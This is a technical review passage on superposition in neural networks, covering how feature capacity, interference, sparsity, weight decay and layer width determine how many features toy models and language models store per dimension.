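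A new feature also adds a little interference to every feature already stored. Guo and colleagues find that this doubles the total interference from adding a feature when all features are equally frequent. That total rises with the number of features stored and falls with width, so a narrow layer leaves some features out even if all are equally frequent.

### How a network divides its dimensions

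Storing a feature is not all or nothing, since a feature can have a large or a small share of a dimension. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call this share the feature's capacity and define it as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum includes feature $i$ itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, 2/5 for each corner of a regular pentagon, and 0 by convention for a feature without a direction. The features in a layer share a total capacity of at most the layer's width $m$.

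Suppose that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss, and that every division of the capacity budget is achievable with some set of directions. At the lowest loss, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't reduce the loss further. All features with a fraction of a dimension must therefore have the same marginal benefit, which is the reduction in loss from a little more capacity. Call this shared value the threshold. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is above the threshold at $C_i = 1$, and no capacity if its marginal benefit is below the threshold at $C_i = 0$.

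Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that the first part of a dimension helps a feature more than the last part. The network then does best by spreading capacity over many features. If returns increase instead, it does best by giving some features a full dimension each and dropping the rest.

Sparsity produces diminishing returns, and Scherlis and colleagues show this exactly in a small network that squares its hidden values. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer hidden neurons than inputs. The weight $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The loss depends on the features' kurtosis $k$, which is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally large. For a feature that is active with probability $p$ and then takes a value spread evenly around zero, $k = 9/(5p)$. The best allocation, with $\lambda$ a constant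 that rises and falls with the price, is

- a full dimension if $v_i \geq \lambda$,
- a fraction of a dimension if $v_i$ is between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$,
- nothing if $v_i$ is lower still.

When features are active on at least 60% of inputs, $k$ is 3 or less, so the middle range disappears and no features share dimensions. When they are active on 1% of inputs, $k$ is 180, and the first small fraction of a dimension given to a feature reduces the loss about 8,000 times as much as the last. A feature can then get some capacity even if it is almost 90 times less important than the least important feature with its own dimension.

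Widening such a network lowers the threshold for giving a feature more capacity. Some features that had a fraction of a dimension get a full one, and some that had nothing get a fraction. If importance falls as $1/i$ along an endless list of features and each is active on 1% of inputs, these formulas give a layer with 1,000 dimensions about 220 features with a dimension each and about 19,500 that share the rest. Doubling the width doubles both numbers. More features escape superposition, as the capacity view predicts, but the number of features per dimension stays the same, as the long-tail view predicts. If the list is finite, widening reduces the number of features per dimension only after the list runs out.

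The features in this example differ in importance but not in frequency. Scherlis and colleagues give every feature the same sparsity and variance, so making features rarer also makes them stronger when active. In Guo and colleagues' networks, features were equally important but differed in frequency. With 10,000 features whose frequencies fell slowly with rank ($\alpha = 0.2$), the more frequent features took up a larger share of a dimension and received less interference. In networks too narrow to store every feature, the rarest features were the last to get a direction.

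Whether features share dimensions also depends on the type of network. A feature's capacity changes smoothly with its importance in the quadratic network, but in the ReLU toy model it often stays near 1/2, the value for opposite pairs. When Scherlis and colleagues trained the ReLU model on six features in three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. The most important features therefore do not always get their own dimensions first.

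### Features that occur together

The cost of sharing depends on how often two features are active together, and the product $p_m\,p_{m+1}$ is correct only if they are independent. Suppose that feature $m$ is active on a fraction $c$ of the inputs that contain feature $m+1$. Sharing then pays if

$$c + \tfrac{3}{4}\,p_{m+1} < 1$$

For a rare new feature, this condition holds unless the feature it shares a dimension with is almost always present. The condition assumes that the two features' strengths are unrelated. If their strengths are always equal when they occur together, the features cancel completely, the loss from sharing doubles, and sharing helps only if $c$ is below about one half. Even then, a network with many features could usually pair a new feature with one that rarely occurs with it.

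Correlation is more harmful when it affects many features at once. Guo and colleagues kept the average number of active features at 20 out of 10,000 but made the number vary more from input to input, so that features tended to be active together. The networks had to be wider to store every feature. Once they stored every feature, their loss rose roughly in line with the variance of the number active. An input with twice as many active features has about twice as much interference on each of them, so inputs with many active features raise the average error by more than inputs with few lower it.

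In these experiments, no feature tends to occur with particular others. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic pattern by training networks to compress lists of the words in passages of internet text. They found that interference between correlated features can be constructive. For instance, if "snow" and "ski" often appear together and their directions overlap positively, each word raises the reading of the other when both are present. The networks arranged features according to which ones occur together and still used ReLUs to prevent false readings.

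Correlation between features can therefore lower the loss caused by packing them into shared dimensions, as well as raise it. It also means that some features may overlap for reasons other than a lack of dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related in the data, as the days of the week are. A wider layer would have room to separate these features, but separating them could make the network worse at its task. If much of the overlap in language models is structural, overlap that persists as networks widen is not by itself evidence for a long tail of rare features.

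### Slow learning and small datasets

A network benefits from a possible lower loss only if training reaches it. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to how steeply the loss changes. A rare feature contributes little to the average loss, so its gradient is small. In the toy model, a feature with its own dimension and a direction of short length $s$ has an expected loss of $\tfrac{4}{3}p(1-s^2)^2$. Under plain gradient descent, its length at first grows exponentially, at a rate of $\tfrac{16}{3}p$ per unit of training time. A feature that is a thousand times rarer therefore takes a thousand times as long to grow to the same length.

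A feature's frequency therefore affects how quickly the network learns it, although frequency cancelled out in the comparison of benefits and drawbacks. Even if the benefits far outweigh the drawbacks, the weights for a feature that occurs once in a billion inputs may have barely changed by the time training stops. Optimisers such as Adam, which both toy studies used, partly compensate by taking larger steps for weights with small gradients. This helps most in the toy model, where each feature has its own weights, and less in a real network, where many features share weights.

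Neither set of experiments tests this limit much. Guo and colleagues start every feature with a direction of length 1, so their networks only have to keep rare features rather than learn them from scratch. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, the larger networks trained on about 41 million inputs, so with $\alpha = 1.2$ even the rarest of the 10,240 features appeared about 130 times.

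A network may also continue to omit a dropped feature that would now be worth storing, because dropped features can be hard to recover. Guo and colleagues note that these features usually end up with a negative bias. Their output is then always zero, where the ReLU is flat, so the bias receives no gradient. The part of the gradient that would improve the feature's own reading is also zero.

Finite training data imposes a different limit. Both studies generated new inputs at every training step, so no input repeated. In a real training set, a feature may occur in only one example, and then nothing in the data distinguishes the feature from the example. Henighan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a network with little data may store examples instead of features. This could be because two examples never occur at the same time, so under the loss formula, storing them in opposite directions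 adds nothing to the loss. If there are fewer examples than features, storing the examples gives a low training loss but does not help with new inputs.

For language models, this limit probably applies only to the very rarest features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would still appear 10,000 times in a training set of ten trillion. But passages that a model has seen only a few times could take up room as rare features do, and a wider layer would fit more of them.

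### Weight decay

Weight decay works against rare features. It shrinks every direction at the same relative rate, while the gradient that maintains a direction is proportional to how often the feature occurs. In the single-feature calculation, with plain gradient descent and a decay rate of $\gamma$, a feature's direction shrinks to zero if its frequency $p$ is below $3\gamma/16$, even if the feature has a whole dimension to itself. Adding width would not lower this threshold. Adam's rescaling of the steps changes the threshold, so this value is not a prediction for real networks, but the calculation shows how weight decay could remove rare features that would otherwise be worth storing.

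The smaller toy networks in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, which used weight decay to control superposition, covered ten settings of $\gamma$ between −1 and 1 and tail exponents from 0 to 2. The update to each direction, on top of the usual gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, was

$$W_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} W_i - \eta\gamma\,W_i & \text{if } \gamma \geq 0 \\ W_i - \eta\gamma\,W_i\left(\dfrac{1}{\lVert W_i\rVert} - 1\right) & \text{if } \gamma < 0 \end{cases}$$

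The researchers counted a feature as represented if its direction vector was longer than 1/2. As $\gamma$ rose, the number of represented features fell smoothly from nearly all of them to about the network's width, and the pattern was similar for all the tail exponents. Changing this one training setting could therefore move a network from strong to weak superposition without any change in its width or data.

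But the experiment partly imposes strong superposition. When $\gamma$ is negative, the second line of the update lengthens any direction shorter than 1, whether or not the feature is worth storing. A feature that is almost never active has hardly any gradient to oppose this lengthening, so its direction ends up near length 1. The networks with $\gamma = -1$ therefore show what happens to the loss when a network represents every feature, but they are not evidence that ordinary training would produce such a network.

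At the same width, the networks in strong superposition had lower losses than those in weak superposition. This is some evidence that packing lowers loss, although weight decay pushed one group towards packing and the other away from it. Guo and colleagues used no weight decay, which makes their networks a cleaner test. In their main experiments on width, the networks still stored more features than they had dimensions at every width.

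*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* classes language models as strongly superposed, even though their training includes no term that lengthens directions. The researchers examined the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score for each token. In all four model families they examined, every token has a direction of non-zero length, although there are many more tokens than dimensions. They suggest that the loss function may be responsible. A language model has to give low scores to all the tokens that don't come next, and a token with a zero direction would get a score of zero in every context. To make a rare token unlikely, the model needs a direction for it that points away from the current activations. This explanation doesn't extend to rare concepts inside the network, because the model doesn't have to score them and can leave them out.

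## How many features a wider layer represents

The simplest way to compare the capacity view with the long-tail view is to train the same network at many widths on the same data and count the features it stores each time. Guo and colleagues did this with the toy model, training a separate network at each width for 30,000 steps. Each of their 10,000 features was active on 0.5% of inputs, so an average input had 50 active features. They counted stored features with the participation ratio $r$, which is roughly the number of directions of appreciable length. The counts barely changed when they repeated several settings with ten random seeds.

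### From partial to full representation

Narrow networks represented some features with directions of length around 1 and dropped the rest, whose directions had lengths close to zero. Nothing in the data distinguished the two groups, so which features a network dropped was a matter of chance. Wider networks dropped fewer features, and above a certain width they dropped none, so all 10,000 features had directions of nearly equal length. Guo and colleagues call it partial representation when a network drops some features and full representation when it drops none. The critical width is the smallest width at which the lengths form a single group. For 50 active features, Guo and colleagues treat networks as fully representing from a width of 350 in an appendix.

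Even the narrow networks that dropped features stored more features than they had dimensions. Features per dimension rose with width at first, peaked around the transition and then fell. The ratio fell because once all 10,000 features have directions, widening the layer adds no more features, so $r/m$ equals $10{,}000/m$. That is about 29 at a width of 350, 10 at 1,000, 2 at 5,000 and 1 at 10,000.

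These networks therefore fit the long-tail view when they are far below the critical width and the capacity view when they are far above it. Adding width increases sharing until there are no more features to represent, and then reduces it.

### Where the critical width comes from

To explain the transition, Guo and colleagues simplify the network. They assume that $r$ features have directions of one common length and share one bias, while the other $n - r$ features have no direction at all. The average squared overlap between these $r$ directions is at least

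$$\frac{r-m}{m(r-1)}$$

which is close to $1/m$ when $r$ is much larger than $m$. They assume that training reaches this minimum and that the interference from many active features adds up to bell-shaped noise. They then find the length, the bias and the number $r$ that give the lowest loss.

If features are rare and each is active with probability $p = E/n$, the loss summed over all features is approximately

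$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,p\,(n-r) \;+\; \tfrac{2}{3}\,p^2\,\frac{r^2}{m}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

The first term is the error from dropped features, which falls in proportion to $r$. The second is the error from interference, which grows as the square of $r$, because each stored feature both receives interference and causes it. The first features stored are therefore cheap and later ones cost more. Adding features stops paying when

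$$\frac{r}{m} = \frac{1}{p\ln(1/p)}$$

For $p = 0.005$ this is about 38 features per dimension. The layer represents everything if all $n$ features fit at that density, which gives the critical width

$$m^* = n\,p\,\ln\frac{1}{p} = E\,\ln\frac{n}{E}$$

With 50 active features out of 10,000, this is 50 times the natural logarithm of 200, or about 265.

The factor $E$ appears because only active features interfere. Doubling the number of active features doubles the interference, so the layer has to be twice as wide to bring it back down. The logarithm comes from the bias, which has to be stronger when features are rarer. The bias must be about $\sqrt{2\ln(n/E)}$ times the typical size of the interference, which is 3.3 times in this example, with 200 features for every active one, and would be only 5.8 times with 20 million. The error that the bias causes in true readings grows with the square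 of the bias, which removes the square root and leaves the logarithm.

Guo and colleagues also trained networks with other numbers of active features. When they divided each width by $E\ln(n/E)$, the transitions lined up, which supports the formula's general shape. The constant in front is much less certain. The derivation assumes that interference is small compared with a feature's usual value, but at a width of 265 the standard deviation of the interference is about half the average value. The general formula also contains a factor for how much active features vary in strength, which equals 1 for their data. If all active features are equally strong, the factor is 0 and the formula gives a critical width of zero, but in the experiments equal strengths gave the largest critical width. Minimising the approximate loss numerically, without the further simplifications behind the formula, gives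 the correct direction for this effect.

The formula also gives a constant number of features per dimension below the transition, but the number rose in the trained networks. Guo and colleagues explain that the number stays constant only when features are much rarer than any they could train on.

The same expression, $E\log(n/E)$, appears in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. Shi and colleagues point out that the compressed-sensing result depends on how the signal is recovered. It applies to methods that search for a sparse signal consistent with the measurements. A single linear map that must recover every possible combination of $E$ active features needs a width that grows almost as $E^2$. The toy model recovers features in one simple step, but training minimizes only the average error, so the network can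 do badly on some combinations.

### Longer lists of features

The critical width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. With 50 features active per input, the formula gives 495 dimensions for a million equally frequent features and 841 for a billion. Increasing the number of features from ten thousand to a billion only about triples the critical width. The number of active features matters far more, since doubling it nearly doubles the critical width.

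Templeton and colleagues found that, on average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token in Claude 3 Sonnet. For 300 active features out of a billion, the formula gives about 4,500 dimensions, a width that is not unusual for a language model.

This is a problem for the long-tail view. If rarer features do not raise the number active at once, a layer of ordinary width might have room for a very long list of features. Widening the layer would then reduce the number of features per dimension, though that number would start at about 220,000.

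Real networks probably do not behave this way. The formula assumes that all features are equally frequent, and it describes the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach for features that occur once in millions of inputs.

### Represented is not the same as readable

A feature can have a direction of full length and still be hard to read. By the approximate formula, a feature stored at the critical width still has half the error it would have if the network dropped it. At half the critical width, a feature has the same error whether the network stores or drops it, but storing it also causes interference to other features that the network has to offset.

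Shi and colleagues therefore count only features that a given type of decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, and divide that number by the width. If a feature counted only when the network explained 90% of its variance, the same formula would give no countable features until the width reached about 1,300, when all 10,000 would count. Features per dimension would then peak at 7.5 instead of 38, and the peak would occur at five times the width. A peak appears with or without the participation ratio, but its height and position depend on which measure is used.

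### When some features are rarer than others

Guo and colleagues' networks also went from representing some features to representing all of them as the layer widened when feature frequencies followed a power law with a tail exponent of 0.2 and 10 features were active per input. The networks represented the rarest features last, so they needed a wider layer to represent every feature than they did when frequencies were equal. But the loss at a given width was lower than with equal frequencies because the frequent features received less interference.

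With an exponent of 0.2, the most frequent of 10,000 features is only about six times as common as the rarest. If the exponent were near 1, as measured for tokens, it would be about 10,000 times as common.

Larger exponents are hard to test because a steep power law allows only a few active features per input. With 10,000 features, an average of 10 active features requires an exponent below 0.995, and an average of 50 requires one below 0.70. Guo and colleagues therefore reduced the average to one active feature per input and tried exponents up to 2. The transition remained recognisable up to an exponent of about 1. At 2, represented and dropped features merged into one group even in narrow networks. The length of a feature's direction varied continuously with its rank, so there was no critical width to measure.

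Language is therefore at the edge of the range where the transition exists, and the only evidence there comes from networks with about one active feature per input, while the theory assumes many. A test that matched language more closely would have tens or hundreds of active features per input, an exponent near 1 in the tail, and a group of very common features with similar frequencies. Guo and colleagues tested only pure power laws.

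The experiments also used finite lists of features, with 10,000 in the main experiments and 65,536 in the largest. The number of features per dimension falls because the list ends. If the list were endless, there would always be more features to add, and these experiments do not show whether the number per dimension would keep rising, level off or eventually fall.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports a count of features in networks that its training rule pushed into strong superposition. In a layer with $m$ dimensions, about $m^2/2$ features had vectors longer than 1, until that count reached the total number of features. At that rate, 20 dimensions would hold about 200 such features and 40 would hold about 800, so doubling the width doubles the number per dimension. These features overlapped almost as little as possible, and $m^2/2$ is about the largest number of directions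 that can all be at the same angle to one another in $m$ dimensions. Because the training rule encouraged superposition, the result is better evidence of how many features a layer can arrange with little overlap than of how many it would store in ordinary training.

### Words from real text

Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress lists of words with natural frequencies and correlations. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear reading recovered the 522 most frequent words with a score of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached that score only with a nonlinear reading. The two groups total 4,595 words, or 5.7 per dimension. The other 5,405 words were in neither group, presumably because the network recovered them less well. This resembles partial representation,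 because the layer represented several times more features than it had dimensions and still left many out.

Widening these networks reduced the overlap within some groups of words before others. In narrow networks, the names of the months overlapped in an ordered pattern, and so did the first ten Roman numerals. As the width increased, the months moved close to right angles with one another while the numerals still overlapped. Prieto and colleagues attribute such differences to how frequent the words are and how they correlate. A single figure for the whole layer would not show these differences, since some features may gain nearly separate dimensions while others still overlap.

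Correlations also make it harder to decide which features to count. The network recovered "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members with a score above 0.5 on new text, but it recovered almost nothing when the input contained only one of these words. Most of the signal came from other words that tend to appear in the same passages. Each word would therefore count as represented if the criterion is what the network can recover in normal text, but would hardly count if the criterion is the word's direction alone.

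Prieto and colleagues give these word counts for only one width. The counts confirm that a network can pack some features together and drop others on realistic data, but they don't show whether the number of features per dimension peaks as the width grows.

### Narrow copies of a language model

In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) looked for the effect of dropped features in a language model. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Their teacher was Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. They trained five students, each for 30,000 steps, with the same depth and vocabulary but different widths.

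To predict the results, they first trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents on three of the teacher's layers. In the middle layer, 28,665 latents were active on more than one token in 100,000, and an average of 218 were active at once. They treated each of these latents as a feature and estimated about 27 features per dimension using $1/(p\ln(1/p))$, the same expression as in Guo and colleagues' approximation. At that rate, storing all the features would take 1,065 dimensions. The estimates for the other two layers were 1,147 and 1,186 dimensions.

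| Student width | Parameters | Features it should hold, of 28,665 | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 | 0.586 |

The loss measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the teacher's, so a perfect copy would score zero. Sarkar and Deka assumed that each student keeps the most important features and drops the rest. They measured a feature's importance by its latent's mean squared activation, then added up the importance of the dropped features. A linear function of this total, with two fitted constants, matched the five losses closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.993.

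The match is weak evidence for a critical width. A smooth power law in the width, with no threshold, fits the same five points slightly better ($R^2$ of 0.998), although it uses three fitted constants instead of two. The two curves differ clearly only for wider students. At 2,048 dimensions, the power law predicts a loss of about 0.45, while the threshold formula predicts about 0.6. All five students were narrower than 1,065 dimensions, so the data don't cover widths beyond the predicted transition.

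The widest student's loss of 0.586 is also hard to explain by a lack of dimensions, because that student had the teacher's width and depth and could in principle have copied it exactly. Sarkar and Deka treat this loss as a baseline that does not depend on width. Incomplete training is a likely cause, since 10,000 more steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8%. If some widths were further from fully trained than others, the baseline would vary with width. The narrower students also had fewer neurons, with 512 per layer in the narrowest and 4,096 in the widest, so part of the difference in loss may come from limits on what they could compute rather than what they could store.

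The predicted width of 1,065 depends heavily on the autoencoder. It equals $218 \times \ln(28{,}665/218)$, and the penalty that keeps the latents sparse largely determines how many are active. If a stronger penalty had halved the number of active latents without changing the number in use, the critical width would have been about 600, and the two widest students should have lost nothing. For one of the other layers, Sarkar and Deka give the average number of active latents as 235 in one place and about 7,400 in another. The larger figure would put that layer's critical width above 10,000. The feature count is also uncertain, because most of the dictionary was in use and a larger dictionary might have found more features.

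Sarkar and Deka also tested whether the students had lost particular concepts, by fitting linear probes to the teacher and three of the students. The probes covered six broad properties, such as whether a text was in French or about sports. At 128 dimensions, where the formula implies the loss of 88% of the features, probe accuracy differed from the teacher's by only 1.3 percentage points on average. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the students lost thousands of fine-grained features but kept enough others to identify the broad concepts. This is plausible, but they left checking whether any individual feature was missing to future work.

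Guo and colleagues cite the experiment as consistent with their theory, but one of their own results shows that loss alone cannot reveal whether a wider model represents more features. They trained a version of the toy model in which every feature's vector had to have the same length, so the network could not drop any feature. The curve of its loss against width still bent in much the same way as the curves for the ordinary networks. A similar curve in a language model could therefore come from interference among features that are all present. To distinguish this from a change in the number of features represented, researchers would need to count the features inside models of different widths, which Guo and colleagues suggest doing with sparse autoencoders.

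## How interference between features falls with width

Interference on each feature can fall as a layer gets wider, even if the layer stores proportionally more features. The size of the possible reduction depends on geometry, and frequent and rare features do not benefit equally.

### The smallest possible average overlap

Take $r$ feature directions, scale each to length 1, and put all their dot products into a table with $r$ rows and $r$ columns. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to $r$. At most $m$ of them differ from zero, because the directions lie in $m$ dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the $m$ eigenvalues are equal, at $r/m$ each. That smallest total is $r^2/m$. Subtracting the $r$ diagonal entries and averaging over the remaining ones gives

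$$\text{mean squared overlap} \;\geq\; \frac{r^2/m - r}{r(r-1)} \;=\; \frac{r-m}{m(r-1)}$$

This minimum is called the Welch bound, after a 1974 result on signals. Guo and colleagues assumed the same minimum when they estimated the critical width. The bound also applies to the largest squared overlap, which cannot be smaller than the average. When features far outnumber dimensions, the bound approaches $1/m$, regardless of the number of features.

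| Features | Width | Features per dimension | Bound on mean squared overlap | Sum over all other features | Typical interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4,096 | 12.2 | 0.00022 | 11.2 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 8,192 | 6.1 | 0.00010 | 5.1 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 8,192 | 12.2 | 0.00011 | 11.2 | 0.09 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the interference on one feature when 50 others are active. Active features have values between 0 and 2, as in the toy experiments, and average 1.

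Doubling both the width and the number of features halves the variance of the interference, even though the summed overlap stays at 11.2. This is because an input still activates only 50 features, and each of them overlaps less with the feature being read. If the wider network also had twice as many features active at once, the interference would stay at 0.12. Rare features add little to the number active, so a network can store many more of them without losing most of this reduction.

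A network benefits from width even if it doesn't arrange its directions carefully. According to the talk slides for *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, random directions in $m$ dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of about $1/m$. For 50,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the best possible arrangement lowers this overlap by only 8%.

In toy networks whose feature directions all had to have the same length, Guo and colleagues found that the mean squared overlap reached the Welch bound at every setting they tested. In the wider networks, training also made large positive errors from interference rarer than in a bell curve with the same variance. Since the ReLU removes negative errors, this lowered the loss without lowering the mean squared overlap. The effect fades when features greatly outnumber dimensions.

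According to the slides, the $1/m$ law is consistent with the fact that a space can hold exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions. The exponential count is how many directions fit when the largest allowed overlap is fixed, while the $1/m$ law describes how overlap changes as the space grows and the number of directions stays fixed. Among 50,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, even the worst pair would overlap by only about 0.1. But small overlaps add up when many features are active, so an exponential number of directions does not mean an exponential number of readable features.

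### From overlap to error

Overlap matters only through the errors it causes. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) worked out these errors for a large version of the toy model, with equally frequent, independent features and separate matrices for writing and reading. They trained networks with up to 8,192 features and found that, as the number of features grew, the network came to process all of them in nearly the same way. Each feature had about the same negative bias, its own signal was multiplied by about the same factor, and the interference on it approached a bell curve with the same spread. In one network with 512 features, the factor was 1.29 and the bias −0.18, and both varied by only about 0.01 between features.

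With this symmetry, the loss depends on only three numbers: the factor, the bias and the size of the interference. Training can set the factor and the bias freely, but the interference has a lower limit very similar to the Welch bound. Cowsik and colleagues built weights by hand that reach this limit, and the resulting loss matched that of trained networks. They also argue that adding another elementwise or filtering operation to the ReLU could improve the loss by at most a constant factor.

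The solution is exact only if the symmetry holds, which their experiments support but do not prove. It also leaves out the partial representation that Guo and colleagues found in narrow networks. Above the critical width, their own approximation gives a loss that falls as $1/m$, and their trained networks roughly followed this trend.

Features in language vary widely in frequency. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* tested whether the law still holds in its larger toy networks, 8 to 1,024 dimensions wide, using the training rule that pulls every direction towards length 1. The loss fell with width as a power law for all three frequency curves, with exponents of 1.01 (exponential), 1.0 (power law with $\alpha = 1.2$) and 0.89 (linear), so doubling the width cut the loss by 46% to 50%. In weak superposition, the predicted exponent for the power-law frequency curve is only 0.2, so doubling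 the width would cut the loss by 13%.

The researchers argue that the exponent is near 1 because an active feature $j$ adds an error to the reading of feature $i$ in proportion to their overlap, and the loss squares that error. A small negative bias removes part of the error but should not change how it scales. The researchers did not solve for the best weights, so for unequal frequencies their explanation is supported by experiments but not derived.

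The experiments were also more likely to show the $1/m$ law because their inputs had only one active feature on average. For that case, Guo and colleagues' formula gives a critical width of about 9, but this is a rough estimate because the formula assumes many active features. Nearly all the tested widths were above this value. With more active features, more of these widths would be below the critical width, where the loss falls more slowly.

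The two groups also report different effects of the number of active features on the loss. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, the loss was roughly proportional to this number, in networks with 1,000 features and at most about 7.5 active. Guo and colleagues found that the loss grew roughly as the square of the number once all features had directions. In both sets of experiments, the loss was roughly inversely proportional to width, so if the square is right, a network with twice as many active features needs four times the width to keep the same total loss.

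### More than $m^2/2$ features

In $m$ dimensions, at most about $m^2/2$ directions can all be at equal angles to one another. That is 8.4 million directions in 4,096 dimensions and 33.6 million in 8,192. With more directions than this, some pairs must overlap more than others.

In toy networks with 1,000 features, the number of features exceeded this limit at widths under 45. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* divides the features of its strongly superposed networks into two groups. Strongly represented features, whose vectors were longer than 1, were mostly the more frequent ones, and their mean squared overlap stayed close to the Welch bound. Weakly represented features, whose vectors were shorter than 1, had mean squared overlaps above $1/m$. Some of these averages were near 1 and hardly fell as the network widened. A squared overlap of 1 means that two features lie along the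 same line, so the network can barely separate them except by sign.

Geometry alone doesn't require this division. The average squared overlap can meet the Welch bound for any number of features above $m$, even when the individual overlaps cannot all be equal. The network could spread the larger overlaps evenly across features, but errors on frequent features add more to the loss, so training reduces those errors first.

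The researchers use the two groups to estimate how fast the loss should fall. If strongly represented features cause most of the loss, it falls as $1/m$. If weakly represented features cause most of it, and their overlaps do not shrink at all, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features ranked below about $m^2/2$. For a power law with $\alpha$ above 1, this total falls as $m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. Across the trained networks, the exponent approximately followed

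$$\text{loss exponent} \;\approx\; \max\{1,\; 2(\alpha-1)\}$$

so it was about 1 up to $\alpha = 1.5$ and then rose, reaching about 2 at $\alpha = 2$.

The estimates do not explain why the larger exponent applies. A sum of two power laws eventually falls at the rate of the slower one, which would give the smaller exponent. At $\alpha = 1.2$, for instance, the estimate for rare features gives an exponent of 0.4, but the measured exponent was about 1, so the overlaps of rare features must have shrunk with width or contributed too little to matter at the widths tested. At $\alpha = 2$, the problem is instead with frequent features, whose errors must fall faster than $1/m$ for the loss to fall as $1/m^2$.

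The researchers suggest that training favours whichever contribution falls faster, but they describe the rule as an observation and cannot predict exactly where the switch occurs. They also call the division into two groups oversimplified, since features probably get gradually less room as they become rarer. In a further test, they used widths from 50 to 150, at which all 1,000 features could in principle have small overlaps. The exponent was again about 1 for $\alpha$ below 1.5. For larger $\alpha$ it rose, but stayed below $2(\alpha-1)$. The rule is therefore better supported for language, where token frequencies have $\alpha$ close to 1, than for steeper frequencies.

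### Frequent features gain more than rare ones

Guo and colleagues describe the unequal treatment of features with a leverage score, which measures how much of the layer's width each feature occupies. With $\hat{W}_i$ again the direction of feature $i$ scaled to length 1, the score is

$$h_i = \hat{W}_i^{T}\Big(\sum_j \hat{W}_j\hat{W}_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}\hat{W}_i$$

Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the scores of all represented features add up to $m$. A feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to approximately

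$$\frac{1}{h_i} - 1$$

If 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions equally, each has a score of 0.1 and a summed squared overlap of 9. A feature with a score of 0.2 would have a sum of 4, and one with a score of 0.05 would have a sum of 19.

The researchers then calculated how small differences in frequency change the best division of room among features. The calculation explains the lower loss they had found with unequal frequencies. The network moves room from rare features to frequent ones, which then need a weaker bias. Part of this gain comes from representing the rare features less accurately.

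They checked the calculation on networks with a tail exponent of 0.2 that were wide enough to represent every feature. At a width of 1,000, the formula for the summed overlap held for individual features at all frequencies. The scores and biases also changed with frequency in the predicted direction, but less than predicted. This is unsurprising, because the most frequent feature was about five times as common as the average, and the calculation assumes much smaller differences. It also assumes that each feature overlaps with all the others regardless of how frequent they are, but trained networks keep frequent features especially well separated from one another.

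Among represented features, Guo and colleagues found that frequent ones had shorter directions than rare ones, whereas *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* found that they had longer ones. The second paper's rule that pulls directions towards length 1 may explain the difference, since it acts most strongly on features with little gradient of their own. Length is therefore a poor guide to how well a network represents a feature, but frequent features had smaller overlaps in both sets of experiments.

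Average interference can fall with width even when rare features gain little. Suppose that 1,000 frequent features account for 90% of all activity, 9,000 rare ones account for the rest, and each group occupies its own 500 dimensions. At the Welch bound, the summed squared overlap is 1 for each frequent feature and 17 for each rare one, so the average weighted by activity is 2.6. If the layer is widened by 50% and all 500 new dimensions go to the frequent features, those features no longer overlap, and the weighted average falls by about a third, to 1.7. The rare features are as hard to read as before.

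Real training would not divide the dimensions so sharply. But the training loss also weights errors by frequency, so a lower loss does not guarantee that rare features are better separated.

### Overlaps in language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* also measured overlaps in its four families of language models, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took the output matrix, which has one row for each token, scaled every row to length 1, and computed the overlap between every pair of rows. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, but the researchers did not fit a line because the data were noisy.

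This result matches the geometric prediction, but random rows would match it too. It suggests that the rows do not crowd into a small part of the space as models widen, but it does not show that training spaced them better than chance would.

This average gives every pair of tokens the same weight, unlike the training loss. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, pairs drawn from the 1,000 most common make up 0.04% of the total, so the average mostly describes rarer tokens. If the rarer tokens had kept large overlaps with one another at every width, as some weakly represented features did in the toy networks, the average would not have fallen as $1/m$. The measurement is some evidence that the typical rare token also benefits from width.

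However, small groups of badly separated tokens could easily go unnoticed. If every token had one near-duplicate, the mean squared overlap would rise by only 0.00002, less than a tenth of its value at a width of 4,096. The measurement also covers only tokens, whose directions researchers can read directly from the output matrix. The long-tail view concerns rare concepts inside the network, whose directions researchers must first find.

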